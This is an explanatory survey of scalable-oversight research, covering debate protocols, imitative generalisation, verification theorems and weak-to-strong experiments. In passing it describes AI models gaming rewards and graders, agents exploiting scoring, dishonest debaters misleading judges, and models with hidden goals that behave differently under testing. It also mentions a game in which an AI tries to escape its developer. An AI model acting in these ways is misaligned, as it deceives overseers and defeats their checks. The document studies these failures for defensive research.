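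*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) examines whether people could work this out from small groups of statements. Sorting the statements into separate topics would help, but a model might produce a long series of statements that blend into each other. The paper's example starts with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and ends with tomatoes being red. Each statement differs so little from the next that there is no natural place to divide the series into topics.

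*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that checking every pair of statements is not enough either. Suppose three claims about one roll are "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4". Each has probability 1/2. Any two are both true only when the roll is 1, which has probability 1/4, and then the third is true as well. If the last claim is instead "it is 2 or 3", the probabilities for single claims and pairs stay the same, but all three can no longer be true at once. A dishonest debater could therefore quote correct figures for every pair and still mislead the judge about the whole. Similar counterexamples exist for larger groups, so researchers would need to understand when such arguments fail, or show that an opponent can always refute them briefly.

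In a comment on the *Notes*, Irving doubts that people could understand a model's statistical knowledge without a simplifying assumption of this kind. Safety would then depend on the simplification leaving out nothing important, or on finding a way to restrict the model to knowledge that people can interpret.

The *Notes* also argue that imitative generalisation does not solve the problem of hidden goals. The model in step 4 learns to answer as people would, but it may do so only because this serves some other aim. Random checks limit how often it can misbehave but not how badly. If it gave a disastrous answer once in 100,000 cases, a check of 1,000 answers would miss the problem 99% of the time.

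### What researchers have tried

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the full method. A commenter on Biddulph's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) saw strong similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on it.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), the study Biddulph was describing, comes closest. A leading language model wrote instructions for a smaller one and repeatedly revised them after seeing how the smaller model scored on a set of tasks. The scoring was designed to reward some bad behaviour. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the smaller model scored on those questions only by following the hint. In another, it scored by agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but not with those of sceptical users.

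Instructions that led to frequent cheating usually described the cheating in plain English. Models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll then told a language model which form of cheating to look for and had it delete the passages describing it from the instructions. The smaller model cheated less and did better by the standards the researchers actually cared about.

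The instructions play the role of Z, and the task score replaces the fit to the data. But the search used no human judgments of plausibility, and a model, rather than people, followed the instructions. The objectionable parts came out only at the end, whereas under imitative generalisation they would count against Z throughout the search. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a human prior would guide the search well.

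The results for searching through text are more encouraging. Language models can now suggest the revisions that Barnes thought people might have to demonstrate, and reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the smaller model as the text search did. However, in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning. This may be because part of what training teaches is hard to put into a single text, or because the search missed better instructions.

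The instructions could also leave out faults that the model already had. In an early version of a word game, the model rarely criticised its own answers regardless of the instructions, so the instructions did not need to describe that fault. Z could likewise omit the habits of the people who use it.

These forms of cheating were all simple enough for the model to carry out after reading a description. Knowing how a protein folds is different, because a reader of the instructions would also need some way to carry them out.

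## Theorems on checking an answer one could not find

People who cannot carry out a skill may still be able to check its results. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes such comparisons exact, and researchers have used it to prove what a weak judge can settle with help from stronger solvers. In most of these theorems the judge is an algorithm. The theorems apply to human judges only as far as the assumptions behind them hold, and learned skills violate some of those assumptions.

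### What a fast judge can settle

In the original theorem about debate, the judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If the judge is given a proposed solution and only has to check it, it can answer the questions in the class NP, which includes sudokus of any size. Irving and colleagues compare P to training on answers that people supply, and NP to training in which people only score a model's answers.

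Two debaters can take the judge further. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" on a question *q* and Bob argues for "no". They take turns making statements *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the judge *H* reads them all and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice can force a win exactly when this formula is true:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind cover all of PSPACE, the questions a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. So for every PSPACE question there is a fast judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. The proof is two sentences long because computer scientists already knew that every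 PSPACE question can take this form.

Such a debate could be about how many primes have up to 100 binary digits. Alice states the number of primes in the whole range and in its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore settle a count over 10³⁰ numbers with 100 additions and one primality test.

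*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if a debate of this kind can decide a question, some debate can decide it with the judge reading only a logarithmic number of places in the transcript. Making the question a thousand times longer adds only a fixed amount to the judge's reading.

But the theorem allows both debaters unlimited computation. To say which half of the range has the wrong count, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains, which is as hard as the original question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to handle all of PSPACE.

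### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions between people with ordinary human limits. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they called an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into those below some number and those above it, and claims that neither group contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without factoring the number. Splitting the groups further does not help, because almost every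 small claim the judge checks will be true, just as in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side could explain that factoring is known to be hard and testing is not. They were more worried about physics, where a simple method let them build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

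Honest arguments can look similar. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two that each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps, and all of them must hold, the argument supports only 55% confidence in its conclusion.

This made the PSPACE theorem much less promising. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class contains the questions with a proof short enough to write out in full for a fast checker that may use random numbers. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem in amplification, where a person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer.

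They also separate knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning from knowledge that comes from patterns in data. Debate is designed to verify the first kind. Long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence even if the expert has no argument that a layperson could check step by step. A learned skill usually lacks such an argument too, which is why the two researchers turned to imitative generalisation.

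### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the computation of both debaters and still guarantees that an honest one can win. This requires the debaters to work through the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so they can no longer focus on one small part of an argument too large to write down.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the zooming and changed what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, defends an answer. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities:

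1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob says how likely it is that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a human judge can settle what is left.

Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she gets it wrong. In the last round, the human's judgment determines the error. In earlier rounds, it depends on how Bob's probability for a claim compares with what his probabilities for its subclaims imply.

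Bob can now answer an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice's overall claim depends on ten subclaims all being true, and Bob knows that exactly one is false but not which. He can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still say that the overall claim is false without contradicting himself. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she will usually pick a true subclaim, and Bob will be off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, he will be off by at most one point, so she gains almost nothing.

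The theorem guarantees Alice a minimum average reward if she is honest, can answer all of her own subclaims, and uses an argument that meets a condition called stability. If she instead answers only 70% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average reward to about 70% of that minimum, whether or not her arguments are stable. Training that maximises reward should therefore favour honesty. When only unstable arguments are available, the protocol rejects true claims rather than accepting false ones.

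Bob's computation grows roughly as 8^n, where n is the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to give a probability to every combination of answers. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend retraining Bob several times for each change to Alice. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability, and corrected it in a July 2026 revision.

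### How much one false step can matter

An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way.

Suppose a claim about a drug rests on a majority of 99 studies, and 66 of them support it. The majority reverses only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If 17 of the 66, chosen at random each time, were wrong, each supporting study would be wrong about 26% of the time and the conclusion 100% of the time, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 studies support the claim, a single error reverses it and ρ is 50. An argument in which all 99 steps must hold has a ρ of 99.

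*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turned this measure into a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob computes ρ for the split, and if it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there. In the drug example, he would pick at random among the 66 studies that Alice says support her. If the majority is really against her, at least 17 of the 66 are false, and he picks a false one at least a quarter of the time without needing to know which ones are false.

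If Alice's original claim is false, Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of staying on a false claim. With 99 subclaims in every split, three levels and a ρ of 4, the full argument has 970,299 final steps. One run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough to expose it with 95% probability. This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does.

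Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. In the same example, suppose ρ is at least 4 at every split. A checker who asks a person ten questions can then be at most 10/64, or about 16 percentage points, more likely to accept the true claim than some well-disguised false version of it. To improve on this limit, a theory of debate would have to assume something about how people reach their judgments.

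#### Checking without an opponent

The same condition lets researchers remove one of the debaters. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Computer scientists have long known that a single untrusted prover can convince a fast judge of any correct PSPACE answer, but the method needs an explicit description of the whole calculation, and nobody can write down human judgment that way. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method works for every calculation that consults a black box such as human judgment, because when the result depends on all of the box's answers being right, the judge has to check them all.

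Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering only calculations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong, so spot checks are enough. If 1% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, their most efficient version needs on the order of 100 human judgments, however many the full calculation would use. That version is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust enough by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

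### Whether a sum of weak cues is stable

In the invented example of 1,600 weak cues, the verdict on a patient depends on their total. The theorems deal with subclaims that are true or false, so we count each cue as one vote for the class it favours. This loses some information and reduces accuracy from 84% to 79%.

For a typical patient, the winning class gets about 818 votes and the other 782. Reversing the verdict would require changing at least 19 votes, so ρ is 818/19, or about 43. That is far better than an argument in which all 1,600 steps must hold. If Alice's verdict were false, checking 130 of her 818 votes at random would expose it with about 95% probability. But an error rate of only 2.3% per vote could reverse the verdict every time if the errors always favoured the same side.

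The margin varies from patient to patient. For about 7% of patients, changing three or fewer votes would reverse the verdict, and ρ is above 260. If the debaters agreed on a limit of 50 for ρ, Bob could reject more than 40% of the verdicts as too sensitive, including many correct ones.

How Alice splits the vote matters too. If she states one total for the first 800 cues and another for the rest, then keeps halving, ρ is 2 at every level, because each total is right only if both of its halves are. It takes 11 levels to reach single cues, and 2¹¹ is 2,048, so random checking would save nothing over reading all 1,600. Presenting all the votes at once avoids this problem, but in prover-estimator debate Bob's computation would then grow as 8¹⁶⁰⁰. The protocol of Li and colleagues can handle such a wide split, because Bob only has to pick a vote at random.

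Stability matters only if the debaters cannot see which votes are false. When each cue's direction is known, Bob can add up the votes himself and point to the error, as in the original form of debate. The case is harder when a model has learned the directions imperfectly. After training on 400 cases, the model had the right direction for about 69% of the cues and the right verdict for about 65% of patients. Both protocols require an honest Alice to answer correctly every subclaim the debate reaches. If Alice were this model, she would give the wrong direction for nearly a third of the cues, and the judge would keep catching her in errors even when her verdict was right. Debate can therefore fail on a sum of weak cues even when the sum is stable, because the model gets too many of the individual directions wrong.

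### Judges who make mistakes

A human checker sometimes misreads a requirement or loses concentration. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a language model about one claim, accepts it after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. They prove limits on how often the person accepts a false claim or rejects a true one, given how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly.

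One of their examples is a conference schedule. Suppose a schedule has 1,000 requirements, and any schedule bad enough to matter breaks at least 50 of them. If a person checks 60 at random and never overlooks a violation, a bad schedule passes less than 5% of the time. But if the person wrongly reports a violation in 2% of checks, a perfect schedule passes only 30% of the time. More checks would catch more bad schedules but also reject more good ones. Smaller, easier checks can help if they reduce the person's error rate enough to offset the larger number of checks.

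Mistakes do more damage when a model learns from the verdicts, because each wrong one may mislead it about later cases.

### Debaters who must learn the judge

The earlier theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to any argument. Lechner and colleagues drop this assumption because they think an AI's advantage is more likely to come from learned facts than from computing power. They support this view with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard computer, if necessary a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any physical device. An AI is a physical device, so however intelligent it becomes, it is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems that are hard for all such computers.

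In each round of their model, one debater, the Proposer, guesses whether the label of a new case is yes or no. The Proposer and the second debater, the Responder, then exchange a fixed number of arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges that includes the real one, but not which one it is. For each possible judge, the correct label for a case is the one the Proposer could defend against any reply. The debaters see the verdict but never the correct label. A bad exchange of arguments can lead even a reliable judge to the wrong verdict, so the debaters may not find out when they have made a mistake.

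The number *d*, which Lechner and colleagues call the debate learning dimension, measures how hard it is to learn a set of judges. It is the largest number of mistakes that the best possible pair of cooperating debaters would make on any sequence of cases, provided the debaters do not use randomness and every verdict follows the judge's own rule. The researchers calculate it from a tree of all possible runs. If *d* is 10, the best debaters make at most ten mistakes, however long they continue. If *d* is infinite, the mistakes are not guaranteed to stop after any number of rounds.

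In a small example, *d* is 10. The same question is repeated every round, and there are 40 possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and the judge says yes only after hearing one particular argument, which the debaters do not know. Cooperating debaters can try two new arguments each round while alternating between guessing yes and no. After 20 rounds they know the answer and have made ten mistakes.

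#### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Debate normally sets the two sides against each other, and Lechner and colleagues constructed a case where this seems to prevent learning. On one special question, the judge announces the right answer regardless of the arguments. On every other question the right answer is no, but the Proposer can defend it against a determined Responder only by guessing a hidden bit specific to that question. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because the judge reveals the answer to the special question the first time it comes up, while opposed debaters can make mistakes in half of all rounds, however many they play.

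Lechner and colleagues' theorem shows that the goal they assume for opposed debaters does not guarantee learning in such cases, which is weaker than their claim that learning is impossible. Under that goal, each debater tries to minimise its avoidable losses in the worst case. The hidden bits already make the Proposer's worst case half of all rounds, so a Proposer who keeps guessing at the special question does no worse by this standard. A Proposer who remembered the judge's answer would meet the same standard and make a single mistake.

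A poorly chosen goal can do even more harm. In another example, a Responder who tries to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to resist the Proposer, because against a perfect Proposer it would lose every round anyway. If it goes along with whatever the Proposer says, then a quarter of the time the pair settles on a wrong answer in the first round and repeats it forever. Counting only the losses the Responder could have avoided fixes the problem in this example.

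The cooperating debaters in these theorems both want the right answer. Assuming this brings back the problem that debate was meant to solve, since an overseer who could rely on it would have much less need of a debate.

#### The effect of wrong verdicts

In the example with 40 arguments, suppose the judge can give five wrong verdicts at the worst possible moments. If the judge says no the first five times it hears the winning argument, the debaters have to try each argument six times to rule it out. They should expect at least about 50 mistakes, instead of the ten they would make with a reliable judge. In general, *k* wrong verdicts can force on the order of *dk* mistakes. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that takes a majority vote among 4*k* copies of the learner and makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average. In ordinary learning from labelled cases, *k* wrong labels add little more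 than *k* mistakes in the long run.

Wrong verdicts can cause harm even when they occur at random. In one example, three of the four possible combinations of arguments lead the judge to the right verdict, and the correct label is the same in every case. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge supports the wrong answer in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments, the verdict is right only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time. The verdicts are then no more informative than coin flips, so no debaters can learn anything from them.

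These results apply most directly where human judgments are the only feedback. They apply less directly to AlphaFold, which learned how proteins fold from measured structures rather than from fallible human judgments.

### Confirming a rule with fewer labels

If someone can measure the outcomes, an overseer can test a model's predictions without hearing an argument. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff with formalizing this idea in 2021 as PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule almost as accurate as the best in a given family.

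In PAC verification, an untrusted prover with plenty of data and computing power helps a verifier who has little of either. The verifier should almost always end up with a nearly optimal rule if the prover is honest, and almost never accept a much worse one if the prover cheats. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) explains that the aim is for the verifier to use fewer labelled cases than it would need to learn a rule alone.

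Whether a verifier can check an answer it could not find depends on what it has to confirm. To confirm that a particular rule is 84% accurate, it only has to count the rule's errors on fresh cases. The number of cases needed depends on how precise the estimate must be, not on how complex the rule is. Confirming that no other rule in the family does better is harder. A dishonest prover could keep the best rule and hand over one that is 75% accurate. A sample would confirm the 75% but would not reveal that a better rule exists.

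Goldwasser and colleagues found one family of rules for which a verifier can rule out this kind of cheating with far fewer cases than learning takes, and another for which checking takes about as many, apart from a logarithmic factor. An overseer who only needs to know whether a model is good enough to use has an easier question to answer.

### What 1,300 cases can confirm

In the 1,600-cue example, an examiner who tests the finished rule on 1,300 fresh labelled patients has a 95% chance of measuring its 84% accuracy to within two percentage points. Comparing the predictions with the labels takes less than four hours at ten seconds per patient, whereas working out the directions of all the cues by hand took 7.3 years of labour.

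A rule learned from scratch on the same 1,300 patients, weighting each cue by its estimated difference between the classes, would be only about 75% accurate. Learning a rule within two points of the best takes about 8,800 patients, nearly seven times as many as checking one to that precision. The gap widens if the same total evidence is spread over more cues. The table compares 1,600 cues with 16,000 weaker ones that would also allow 84% accuracy if someone knew all their directions.

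| Labelled patients | Accuracy of a rule learned from them, 1,600 cues | Accuracy of a rule learned from them, 16,000 cues | Margin of error if they test a finished 84% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 75% | 61% | ±2.0 points |
| 8,800 | 82% | 72% | ±0.8 points |
| 88,000 | 84% | 82% | ±0.2 points |

The last column is the same for both sets of cues. Checking a rule's overall accuracy gets no harder as the rule becomes more complicated. For an overseer who cannot reconstruct what a model has learned, this is the most encouraging result in this area of theory.

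The examiner must choose the patients after the prover has committed to the rule, and the prover must not have seen their labels. Even then, the result applies only to patients of the kind the examiner sampled. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that shifts every cue by 0.025 standard deviations towards the first class. These small shifts would add up, and the model would then classify 98% of the first class correctly but only 50% of the second. Testing even a million patients on the old scanner would not have revealed this problem.

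A large test can also miss errors on a rare kind of patient within the same population. If 1 patient in 1,000 has an unusual condition and the model is wrong about all of them, its overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, well within the margin of error. A model that could recognise when it was being tested could do far worse in use than on the test, and a larger sample would not reveal this.

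The protocol of Li and colleagues has a guarantee that covers each question separately, so it does not depend on a sample. It could in principle settle the verdict on one patient from the new scanner. But the debaters would need a stable argument in which the model could answer every step correctly, and the judge would still have to know how the scanner affects the cues.

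## Experiments with judges weaker than the systems they judge

To test whether a weak judge can supervise a strong system, researchers have to give the system an advantage over the judge on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Some let the debaters read a text that they hide from the judge. Others use a judge with less computing power, such as a smaller model or a simple program. In a few experiments, the strong system has a learned skill that the judge lacks. Only these bear directly on whether people can supervise learned skills, because a debater can quote a hidden text or go through a long calculation step by step but may have no way to convey a skill.

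### Hidden texts and missing facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier debate experiments. When the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Without a hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question on their own. Debate helps more when there is a hidden text because the honest side can quote the passage that settles the question.

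In their own study, from October 2026, they hid no information from the judges. They recruited 507 people for several experiments on ten little-known scientific and technical developments. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

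The rise is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it, and 92 coin flips would quite often give 53 heads. If they had ignored the debate and guessed again at random, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%, more than half of the gain. Voting gave a more convincing result. When the researchers grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

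Language models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to about 48%.

The human judges in this study lacked facts that anyone could look up and state in one sentence. The study is therefore better evidence about talking people out of false beliefs than about conveying a skill.

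### Less computing power

In the 2018 amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues supplied all the necessary facts with each question, so the weak party lacked only computing power. One task was to work out where an item ends up after as many as 64 repetitions of the same shuffle. Someone who can follow only one shuffle could ask where the item is after 32 repetitions, and then where an item in that position ends up after another 32. Halving the number of repetitions six times in this way reduces the problem to single shuffles.

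Models that learned these tasks from correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues expect splitting to remain much easier to learn than the whole task. But that helps only if someone knows how to split the question, and nobody has found a way to do so for identifying a patient's sex from a retina.

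#### Debate as a training method

Most debate experiments use models that have finished training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses debate to train a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts are used to train another model. Reward hacking is when the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task.

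The Google DeepMind team trained a model on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution and another criticised it. The judge gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems, so it helped train a solver clearly better than itself.

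The researchers had to restrain the critic to get this result. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They note that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms.

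The judge's task was also easier than it would be for many learned skills. A critic can point to the line where a proof goes wrong, and a weaker model can often check that line. When a network's answer depends on thousands of faint cues in a photograph, a critic can't single out one step for the judge to check.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as the overseen system becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it:

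- In debate, the guard is the judge.
- In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- In the backdoor game, the guard inspects a program for hidden behaviour.
- In a role-play, the guard tries to stop an AI from escaping the company that built it.

They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A model with a lead of 400 points should win about 91% of these votes. Each model also received separate ratings for its skill as guard and as opponent in each game. A guard rated *G* beats an opponent rated *H* with probability

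1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating skill in each game to general ability, and used them to estimate how often the guard would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points higher. The guard would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the role-play. In debate it would succeed 51.7% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% a judge would get right by flipping a coin.

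These estimates already assume the guard can work in stages, supervising a slightly stronger model that then supervises a stronger one, and every stage has to succeed. In an invented example, the game favours the guard by 400 points when both sides have equal general ability, and each extra point of ability adds one point of skill. Against an opponent 400 points more able, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, all three succeed 56% of the time.

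In debates about common misconceptions, stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, while more capable judges did better. This is encouraging if the judge can be improved. But general ability combines knowledge, computing and learned skill, and in some of the debates the judge also couldn't read the article being debated. We therefore can't tell from these estimates how well debate would work if the judge lacked only a skill.

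### Weak teachers and strong students

Chess puzzles come closer to that case. In a study from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new cases. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They hoped the student would draw on what it had learned in its earlier training and outperform its teacher. They measured the share of the gap it recovered:

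share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct answers. For example, if the teacher solves 40% of puzzles, the student 56% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, where the model had to name the best first move, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing. The share could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but with the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise ever stronger systems. Burns and colleagues got better results by placing two intermediate-sized models between teacher and student, each teaching the next.

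The student in this experiment may have known things about chess that its teacher did not, but the teacher only gave quick answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the same teacher could have done with time, helpers and a way to divide the problem. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may be too easy. The students had trained on text written by people, which already included examples of human-level performance. Future models may also imitate human mistakes more easily than these students imitated a small model's mistakes.

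#### What followed

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the experiments with open models. It tried additions to the basic method, but only one showed possible signs of helping consistently. That addition rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) tested whether a weak teacher has to show its working. On school mathematics problems, a teacher that gave only answers got 14.6% right and its student got 13.6%, against a ceiling of 30.9%. When both wrote out their steps, the teacher got 74.8% and the student 75.2%, and on harder problems the student recovered about a third of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. This suggests that weak teachers may struggle to supervise skills that nobody can write out as steps. The comparison is imperfect because arithmetic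 does have steps, which the researchers chose to leave out.

Another approach is to discard the teacher's worst labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether its answer was right. On chess puzzles, 95% of the labels this filter kept were correct, and students learned about as much from them as from true answers. But they had trained the filter on puzzles of the same kind with known solutions. In mathematics and general knowledge, a filter trained on one set of questions also worked on another, though it did worse when the type of task changed. For a skill like chess, the overseer would still need a stock of solved cases.

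In April 2026, AI agents made rapid progress on a version of the problem that used chat data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small models in seven days, and that copies of Claude then raised this to 97% in five more days for about $18,000. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared in production models. The agents could search for a better method because a server scored their attempts, which an overseer without the correct answers could not have done.

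### Drawing out a skill without labels

People are poor at telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, and language models are much better at it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used this skill to test a method that needs no human labels. They showed a model pairs of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's.

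The method searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives each set a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label of case *i* | case *i* and all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part is high if the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that all the labels follow one idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling post A as more likely than post B to be the man's and also post B as more likely than post A. The number α sets the weight of the first part. The search starts with a few random labels, often eight, then relabels one case at a time and usually keeps only the changes that raise the score.

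The resulting model was right 80% of the time, matching a model trained on the true labels. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. They were right only 54% of the time on the examples they labelled for training, and training on those labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

Here people obtained a skill from a model without having it themselves. They contributed only a question, which was enough because the model already had a concept that matched it. When Wen and colleagues secretly decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. A few examples could convey that preference, but it would be harder to ask for a skill that has no name.

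#### The wrong idea

Labels can also be consistent with each other because they follow an idea that nobody asked for. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind, including one similar to Wen's that needs less compute. They also tested methods meant to improve answers to hard questions by training on easy ones.

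In one experiment, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to an arithmetic problem. The researchers picked one solution at random and added a sentence in which a character agreed with it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually fell by less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense, so the drop depended on how noticeable the cue was to the model.

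Political claims were harder. The researchers tested the methods on whether statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were true. For nearly every method, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, although leaning and accuracy were unrelated in the data. Only one family of methods, which combined many probes, avoided this, and it was unreliable on other tasks.

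The methods were also overconfident on questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with political value judgments, which a good method should score near the middle. They then measured how much of the spread in scores came from the arithmetic. A figure of 50% would mean that scores were as spread out for the value judgments as for the arithmetic, and every method stayed below 60%. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's March 2026 summary, reports that one method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

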